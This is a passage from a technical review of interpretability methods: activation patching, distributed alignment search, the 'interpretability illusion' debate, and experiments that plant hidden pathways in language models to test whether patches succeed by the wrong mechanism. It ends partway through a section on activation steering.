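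The mean-difference test repeated an experiment on how models track which attribute belongs to which entity. It used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the result averaged over all layers. The SAE test used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model. The DAS test used 1,000 activations from a price-tagging task in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

They compared the natural and intervened activations using the earth mover's distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the average distance between their members under the best possible pairing:

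$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)}\|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways to pair them. In practice they used a fast approximation over all the dimensions of the activation. As a baseline, they made the same comparison with the matching natural activations in place of the intervened ones. The distance for the intervened activations was above the baseline for all three methods.

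Grant and colleagues write that their result shows divergence is present, but does not by itself invalidate the methods or their conclusions. The earth mover's distance also does not fully match the definition, because it compares whole distributions. If natural states are 0 and 2 in equal numbers and an intervention always gives 2, the distance is 1, although every intervened state is natural. Their additional measures, such as the distance to the nearest natural activation, test more directly whether single states are unusual.

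None of these distances measures how much an unusual state disturbs the rest of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer some evidence on this and distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input either as a different ordinary input or in a way it never treated any input in training.

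Li and Janson applied optimal ablation, which inserts the least harmful constant, to the name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, this constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. All three constants delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra harm entirely to spoofing. But the best constant also did only 17.7% as much harm as the component's value on a random other input, and those values are natural on their own. Much of the spoofing may therefore come from ordinary values inserted on the wrong input.

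### When divergence is harmless

The next layer of a network multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The null space of $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. If an intervention pushes the activation off the natural distribution by such a vector, the layer's result stays the same:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv$$
$$\phantom{W(h + v)} = Wh + 0 = Wh$$

In the slides for a conference talk on the work, Grant and colleagues give a small example:

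$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Wv = \begin{bmatrix} 1 - 1 \\ 2 - 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The layer maps both $h = (3, 1)$ and $h + v = (4, 2)$ to $(2, 4)$. Adding any multiple of $v$ leaves this output unchanged, but it does change the separate products inside the multiplication. In the top row, adding $v$ once raises the first coordinate's contribution from 3 to 4 and lowers the second's from −1 to −2. A claim about the layer's output therefore still holds after the intervention, but a claim about how much each coordinate contributes may not.

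The same idea extends to everything the network does after some point. For a function $\psi$ and a set of activations $X$, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

Divergence can also be harmless when it is not a fixed vector of this kind. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate $b$, and natural inputs give the pairs $(a, b) = (10, 3)$ and $(2, 1)$. Patching $b$ from the second pair into the first gives $(10, 1)$. No natural input produces that pair, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive. The patch would not mislead an experimenter who wanted to find out which coordinates affect the output.

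Researchers have mostly found directions to which models respond weakly rather than not at all. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions around natural activations in which small changes have little effect downstream. The plateaus are wider in some directions than in others, so the length of a divergence poorly predicts its effect.

The evidence on SAE reconstructions is mixed. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. But the gap generally shrinks when the random directions have the same correlations between coordinates as real activations, and at layer 6 it almost disappears. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved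 activations towards either a natural activation or its reconstruction, and the model responded almost identically. Reconstructions do diverge from natural activations, but much of the divergence may have little effect on the output.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In their slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found *a* pathway that does X from the claim to have found *the* pathway that does X. By making a pathway work in an unnatural state, a researcher can prove that it exists, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can make a definitive list of harmless divergences, because the list depends on the claim. A researcher may even want activations to diverge, for example to test whether a supposed null space really has no effect.

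### When divergence gives the right answer by the wrong route

The simplest harmful case in their paper involves no unusual values at all. Suppose a network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. A target input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $y = 1$. A source input gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and $y = -1$. Patching only $h_2$ from source to target gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, and now $y = 1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, exactly the source's score. An experimenter might conclude that $h_2$ carries the decision, although on natural inputs the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

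Their main concern is hidden pathways like the neuron $d$ in the little network, though the term also covers directions and whole subcircuits that natural inputs leave inactive in a given context. They illustrate the problem with a network that takes a four-number activation $h$, computes three hidden units and adds them up:

$$\begin{aligned} h'_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ h'_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ h'_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \\ s &= h'_1 + h'_2 + h'_3 \end{aligned}$$

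The network answers A if $s > 0$ and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, which Grant and colleagues call case 1 and case 2. The class means are $\mu_A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and $\mu_B = (0, 0, 1, 0.5)$, so the mean difference is

$$\delta = \mu_A - \mu_B = (0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0,\; -0.5).$$

Adding $\delta$ to the class-B activations should make the network answer A, and it does:

| Input | Activation | Hidden units | Score | Answer |
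|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

In case 1, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is zero on all four natural inputs. It switches on because it subtracts the fourth coordinate, which is now −0.5, a value that no natural input has. The unit therefore receives $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. Without the −0.5, it would have stayed at zero. The patch gives the expected answer, but it isn't evidence that the network normally recognises class A this way.

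Grant and colleagues describe the patch as crossing the decision boundary only by activating the hidden route. That is right for case 1 but not for case 2, where the score comes from the first unit, which is also active on one of the natural class-A inputs. Even so, case 2 is not quite a natural success. The first unit receives

$$0.75(0.5) + 0.25(0.5) + 0.5(0.5) - 0.5 = 0.25,$$

and the fourth coordinate supplies 0.25 of this, which is all that remains after the subtraction of 0.5. On natural class-A inputs that coordinate is zero. The patched activation has a nonzero value there only because $\delta$ removed half of what the class-B input had. The network therefore answers A through a normal unit, but with the help of a leftover from class B.

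### Testing the projection check

To confirm that divergence caused the flip, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of class-A activations. Here the hull is the line segment between $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. The projected point no longer activates the third unit, and the network no longer answers A. They take this to confirm that the original effect did not come from a mechanism within the natural set.

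The calculation is right, but the evidence is weak. Both patched activations project to the same point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which is class A's own mean. On that point all three units are exactly zero:

$$\begin{aligned} 0.75(0.5) + 0.25(0.5) - 0.5 &= 0 \\ 0.5 - 0.5 &= 0 \\ 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

The network scores the average of class A at 0, so it answers B. Any patch that projects to this average will no longer flip the answer, whatever route it used. The case-2 patch also fails the check, although it never activated the hidden unit.

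The check can also fail in the other direction, by passing a patch whose original effect came entirely from the hidden pathway. Suppose instead that 60% of class-A inputs are case 1 and 40% are case 2. The mean difference becomes $(0.6, 0.4, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first class-B activation gives $(0.6, 0.4, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit is again the only active one, with a value of 0.5. Projecting this activation gives $(0.6, 0.4, 1, 0)$, where the first unit has a value of 0.05, so the answer is still A and the patch passes.

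Projection changes the activation and can therefore change the route. It also relies on the convex hull, which may contain points that no natural input produces, like the inside of the weekday loop. In this network, switching off only the third unit is more informative. The score then falls from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 but stays at 0.25 in case 2, and the natural inputs' scores don't change. Grant and colleagues also recommend comparing which units are active in natural and patched runs, which would detect case 1 but not the leftover in case 2.

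In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and found that distance from the natural distribution did not reliably identify the patches that succeeded through those pathways. The next section discusses this problem and possible remedies.

### A patch that looks safe until the context changes

An intervention can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the same network to show how. The hidden layer gets a fourth unit that is always zero, and another part of the model adds a context value $v_4$ to it. A final layer then computes scores for three classes, A, B and C:

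$$\begin{aligned} \hat y_A &= h'_1 + h'_2 + 0.5h'_3 \\ \hat y_B &= 0.25 \\ \hat y_C &= h'_3 + (h'_4 + v_4) - 1 \end{aligned}$$

Here $h'$ is the vector of hidden units. The model picks the highest score, and a tie goes to the class that comes first. For the patched input in case 1, $h' = (0, 0, 0.5, 0)$, so

$$\hat y_A = 0.25, \qquad \hat y_B = 0.25, \qquad \hat y_C = 0.5 + v_4 - 1 = v_4 - 0.5.$$

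At low values of $v_4$, the tie goes to A and the patch seems to work. Once $v_4$ exceeds 0.75, the answer becomes C.

An unpatched class-B input has $h' = (0, 0, 0, 0)$ and scores of $0$, $0.25$ and $v_4 - 1$, so the network classifies it as C only when $v_4$ is above 1.25. The threshold is also 1.25 for the natural class-A input in case 1, and 1.5 for the one in case 2. The patch therefore causes a wrong answer when $v_4$ is between 0.75 and 1.25. This range is wider than the one Grant and colleagues state, because they say only that natural inputs do not give C when $v_4$ is below 1.

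| Input | $v_4 = 0.5$ | $v_4 = 1$ | $v_4 = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural B, case 1 | B | B | C |
| Natural A, case 1 | A | A | C |
| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | A | C | C |

An experimenter who tests the patch only at $v_4 = 0.5$ will see just the intended change from B to A. At $v_4 = 1$, the same patch gives an answer that neither class would naturally get. This happens because the third unit adds 0.5 to the score for C in every context, which is too little to change the answer when $v_4$ is low.

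The patch for case 2 avoids this problem because it produces hidden units of $(0.25, 0, 0, 0)$, the same as the natural class-A input in case 1. Its answer therefore changes to C at the same threshold, 1.25. The original test could not have revealed this difference between the two patches because both changed the answer from B to A.

This matters for control as much as for description, because the patch can produce C in a context that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that testing every context is infeasible, and they recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and test their interventions in varied contexts. In this example, checking the final scores would also have helped, because between $v_4 = 0$ and $v_4 = 0.5$ the patched input's score for C rises from −0.5 to 0 and stays 0.5 above the natural inputs' score, even while the answer is still A.

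## Searching for a subspace: success through a route the model does not use

The mean-difference patch in the last section activated a hidden pathway by accident. The risk is greater with distributed alignment search (DAS), because it optimises its directions for an objective that depends only on the model's output. If a hidden pathway produces the right output, the search can find it as easily as the route the model normally uses.

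### How the search works

A model may spread one variable over many neurons, and swapping single neurons between runs will then miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes AND for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

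$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers "true" if $o > 0$. The proposed algorithm keeps each input in its own variable and returns "true" if both are 1. We compare the two by running both on the target input (0, 1), but with the first variable taken from the source input (1, 1). The algorithm then has two 1s and returns "true". Making the same swap with $h_1$ in the network gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which means "false", so the network seems to work differently. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees, however, makes its coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first of these and then undoing the rotation gives $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$, which means "true".

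In a trained model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, then chooses a layer and the number of coordinates that each variable should occupy.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm runs on the target with one variable taken from the source, and its answer becomes the training label.
3. The network runs on the same target with the corresponding coordinates swapped:

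$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h^{\text{trg}} + D\,R\,h^{\text{src}}\big)$$

4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation $R$ to bring the network's output closer to the label. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. A later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

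Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The algorithm they proposed checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the best of three DAS runs reached 100% accuracy on the training data, while none of the whole-neuron alignments they tried exceeded 73%.

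They also found a subspace in a version of BERT that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word's identity, with 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore held the two words rather than the relation between them, so even perfect accuracy may not show what a subspace represents. The same kind of split failed for the equality network, where accuracy was about 51%.

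### How a patch can combine two useless directions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a more serious problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. Let $n$ and $d$ be perpendicular unit vectors. On ordinary inputs, activations vary along $n$ according to the concept of interest, but their value along $n$ does not affect later layers. Their value along $d$ does affect later layers, but it is the same for every ordinary input. Patching along $n$ alone therefore has no effect, and neither does patching along $d$ alone, which replaces a value with itself.

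Now patch along their combination, $v = (n + d)/\sqrt2$. If the source has the value $a$ along $n$ and the target has $b$, their projections onto $v$ differ by $(a - b)/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{a - b}{\sqrt2}\,v = \frac{a - b}{2}\,(n + d).$$

If $a - b = 4$, the patch adds 2 along $n$ and 2 along $d$. Only the change along $d$ affects the output. The patch uses the information in $n$ to move $d$ to a value it never naturally takes.

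A toy network from the paper, with one sign changed for simplicity, shows that this can imitate the real mechanism exactly. For an input $x$ it computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron plays the part of $n$, the second is $d$, and the third carries the input to the output. With a target input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Output |
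|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The combined direction gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, so its interchange accuracy would be 100%, the same as the third neuron's. Optimising for interchange accuracy would therefore not favour either one.

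The patch is also most effective when $v$ mixes $n$ and $d$ equally. For $v = n\cos\alpha + d\sin\alpha$, the patch changes the activation along $d$ by $(a - b)\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. The same construction works for subspaces with more dimensions, because adding directions that hardly vary with the concept has little effect on the patch.

### The evidence from GPT-2

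Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small as it completed "John gave a book to" with the other person's name. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name movers in later layers use this signal. The MLPs seemed to play little part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find one direction for name position among the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

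They then split each direction into a part that does not affect the output of the relevant later weights and an effective part that does. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means the average difference changed sign.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
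| Its effective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction works much better than either of its parts, as the derivation predicts. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the ignored part of the residual-stream direction leaves most of its effect intact. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training, so the MLP result is not simply a failure to generalise.

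Their most persuasive experiment used an MLP with random weights. They trained DAS on its activations and added the change caused by each patch to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. Because the MLP's weights were random, this effect cannot depend on anything the layer learned about names.

They also expect the illusion to be common. An MLP typically has four times as many hidden neurons as output dimensions, so most directions among those neurons must have no effect on its output. The hidden neurons still contain information about name position, because they read it from the residual stream. The MLP's output weights can also usually write to any direction in the stream, including the one that carries the signal between the attention heads. Any MLP between two communicating components is therefore likely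 to offer suitable choices of both $n$ and $d$.

In the larger GPT-2 XL, they fitted a separate DAS direction to each of 40 pairs of facts. Patching along these directions often changed the recalled fact, but patching the whole MLP or the effective part alone had little effect.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. Ordinary inputs often move activations partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have an ignored part. They demonstrate this on the toy network's third neuron, which is plainly the natural route. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, and the neuron's direction splits into an ignored part and an effective part:

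$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

For inputs of 1 and 5, patching the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching the effective part gives only 1.8. Even the natural route would count as an illusion by this test.

That result depends on using the effective part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales this part to length 1, and they argue that rescaling makes the problem worse. In the toy network, rescaling removes the problem, because the patch then adds $\frac45(0, 2, 1)$ to the activation and the output is again 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the illusory direction, since a network with one output has only one effective direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. The toy network is therefore too simple for this test to work at either length. GPT-2 small is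 less restricted, because its MLPs write to a stream with 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak. The model gets about 92% of the answers right, so they would treat a search as failed if the direction it finds flips only 4% of answers. A large proportional drop in logit difference can leave the model's answers unchanged. For example, if there are only two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so we shouldn't expect patching a single component to flip many answers.

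Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger on factual recall. A direction trained on a single pair of facts can match the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and there is no reason to expect that direction to work for other facts.

The two groups, which both include Atticus Geiger, agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They would call a confirmed dormant route a discovery about the network's causal structure. That description fits the claim that the route exists, but not the claim that the model ordinarily uses it. For the MLP, the experiment with random weights is good evidence that the model does not ordinarily use the route. Neither paper established whether a search in a language model can reach high accuracy mainly through a hidden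 pathway.

### Why more flexible maps make the problem worse

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find a variable only if the model keeps it along straight directions. Some variables have a different shape, such as the loop of weekdays in the last section. A curved map could find these, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The proof has five assumptions:

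- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables and put them into separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to produce an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

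The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy for a network with random weights. On the name task, they reached 100% for randomly initialised Pythia language models. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while a rotation came close only after training.

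Even with flexible maps, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the whole first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. Still, a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence of how a network normally computes unless the same map scores poorly on an untrained network.

Limiting the search to rotations makes the score more informative, but this relies on the assumption that the model stores its variables along straight directions. Misleading results are still possible, because the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear. Geiger and colleagues had also found that the accuracy of ordinary DAS rose above chance in random networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

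### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches use the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen therefore added their own hidden pathways to four models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B). They tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that", and choosing "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet".

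Each added unit reads the input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP along a direction $u$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{benchmark prompts}} u^\top \tilde x + \text{a small margin}$$

The threshold $b$ is higher than $u^\top \tilde x$ can reach on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is always zero without an intervention. Suppose $u^\top \tilde x$ never exceeds 3 on these prompts, has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.4. A patch that raises $u^\top \tilde x$ to 4.4 activates the unit, which then shifts the logit difference by about 3. Half of the 24 units in each configuration respond to patches that go beyond the natural range along the main directions of natural variation, and the other half respond to patches along directions in which natural inputs barely vary.

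Liu and Chen made four versions of the pathway. In one, the added units write directly to the output. In another, they drive one existing neuron outside its normal range, and in a third, they do this to 64 neurons. In the hardest version, they drive 128 neurons but keep each within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual. Switching off the added units shows how much any patch relied on them.

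The table gives the share of successful DAS patches that got more than half of their final logit difference from the planted pathways. It covers the three versions that involve unusual activity in single units, with DAS trained while the pathways were present.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
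| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

This answers the question left open by the dispute over GPT-2. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, DAS succeeded on 87% to 91% of examples, and nearly all of those successes came mainly from pathways that ordinary prompts never activate. In such cases, high interchange accuracy is no evidence about the natural mechanism. DAS used the planted pathways less on the verb task, probably because the natural signal is stronger there, though it used them more in the larger models.

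These patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching, so following their sensible advice does not rule out the problem. But Liu and Chen deliberately made the pathways powerful, so their figures measure what DAS does when a convenient shortcut exists, not how often training creates one.

### Detecting the wrong route

If unnatural activations cause wrong-mechanism successes, the obvious test is to measure how far an activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer but stopped giving it when they switched off the planted units. They scored such tests by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a random genuine success. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

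Two common measures are the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat approximation of the nearby natural activations. Both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, the wrong-mechanism successes were thus usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the natural route often needs a larger one. Grant and colleagues' test adds the unnatural part of a patch to other natural activations and checks whether the outputs change. Its scores were inconsistent, ranging from 0.23 to 0.87.

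Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For every later MLP neuron at the final token, they record the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the patched run with each of these neurons clamped to its range, so that a neuron above its maximum is set back to that maximum. The Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\mathrm{LD}|}.$$

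In an invented example, if the patched logit difference is 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the median natural size is 3, then HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The patch got as much support from unusual activity as an ordinary prompt typically gives its answer.

For the three versions with unusual activity in single units, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model. This is least surprising for the entirely new units. Their natural range is zero, so clamping switches them off, which is almost what Liu and Chen defined as the right answer. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

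The test often fails when every neuron stays within its normal range. In those cases, HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. For example, in the four-number network from the last section, clamping would detect the case-1 patch but miss the leftover from class B in case 2, because the active unit there has a normal value.

To catch unusual combinations, Liu and Chen also moved each later layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping it. This raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the pronoun task the scores were only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither version of the test covers pathways through attention or at other token positions, and self-repair by later layers can distort the result.

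### How often this happens without planting

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the same four models without planted pathways, and added the name task for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task.

They also ran DAS while barring it from the direction ordinary DAS had found and from the main directions of natural variation. If the natural signal lay entirely in those excluded directions, any success would have to come from directions that don't carry it. With one main direction excluded in Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that natural representations can extend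 across many directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted successes on the verb task were suspicious with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in each case. On the pronoun task, where the samples were smaller, 12% to 14% were suspicious. All these cases occurred at the final token and involved ordinarily active neurons that the patch had pushed outside their normal range. Because Qwen2.5-7B has no planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen can call these cases only candidates for wrong-mechanism success.

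The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only one kind of pathway, the kind that pushes single neurons outside their normal range. In the planted models, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. Ordinary interventions on these tasks rarely seem to depend on extreme neuron values, but nobody yet knows how often they depend on unnatural combinations of normal values.

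### Keeping patches close to natural states

Grant and colleagues try to prevent the problem during the search itself. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should create, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. Their counterfactual latent loss penalises patched activations for differing from this target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

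On the price-tagging task from the last section, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial classification task, a version applied only to the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance along them from 0.032 to 0.007. It also helped DAS transfer to classes it was not trained on. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

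The method needs natural examples with exactly the right combination of values. The price-tagging data had few of these, so Grant and colleagues generated more. The average of natural activations may also be a poor target, since their own four-number network classifies the average of class A as B. Most importantly, the loss penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and they acknowledge that reducing divergence is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results make this limitation more serious, because the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closer to natural activations.

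Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in the layers after the patch. They tested this on the pronoun task in GPT-2 with planted single-unit pathways. Without the penalty, 98.5–100% of DAS successes came mainly from the planted pathways; with it, only 4.5–4.7% did. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so a usable natural route was available even without the penalty. But when they barred the search from the natural directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways. The penalty can favour the natural route over a shortcut, but it cannot reliably make the search fail when only the shortcut remains. They have not tested it on models larger than GPT-2 small.

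As Liu and Chen describe it, the method in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) moves steered activations back towards natural ones. It does this with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, which is trained on a language model's activations. This could avoid the problem of averaging, since a generator can learn curved or separate regions. But the method corrects activations only at the place of the intervention. An activation that looks natural there can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the run, and the correction itself may change how the language model reaches its answer.

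## Activation steering: how adding a direction changes behaviour

To test a description, DAS searches for a direction and swaps values along it between runs. Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt, usually to change what the model does. Researchers often also use a successful steering vector to infer how the model represents a concept. If adding a direction makes a model more honest, they conclude that the model represents honesty as that direction. Recent experiments make this inference much harder to defend, and steering also controls behaviour less reliably than early results suggested.

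### Building a steering vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the most common recipe:

1. Collect a set $P$ of texts that show the behaviour and a set $N$ of texts that do not.
2. Run the model on both sets and save an activation $h_j$ from the same layer for each text.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector:

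$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

4. On a new prompt, replace the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$ and let the later layers run. The number $\alpha$ is the dose.
5. Measure the behaviour at several doses.

A popular version, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), uses pairs that consist of the same prompt with two opposed answers.

For a small invented example, suppose two joyful texts give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two neutral ones give (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (2, 2) and (1, 2), so $v = (1, 0)$. Suppose also that each unit of $v$ adds 1.1 to the logit of "happy", 2.2 to the logit of "ecstatic" and nothing to the logit of "table". In terms of probability, this multiplies the weight of "happy" by about 3 and that of "ecstatic" by about 9. If these are the only possible next words, the probabilities change as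 follows:

| Dose $\alpha$ | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
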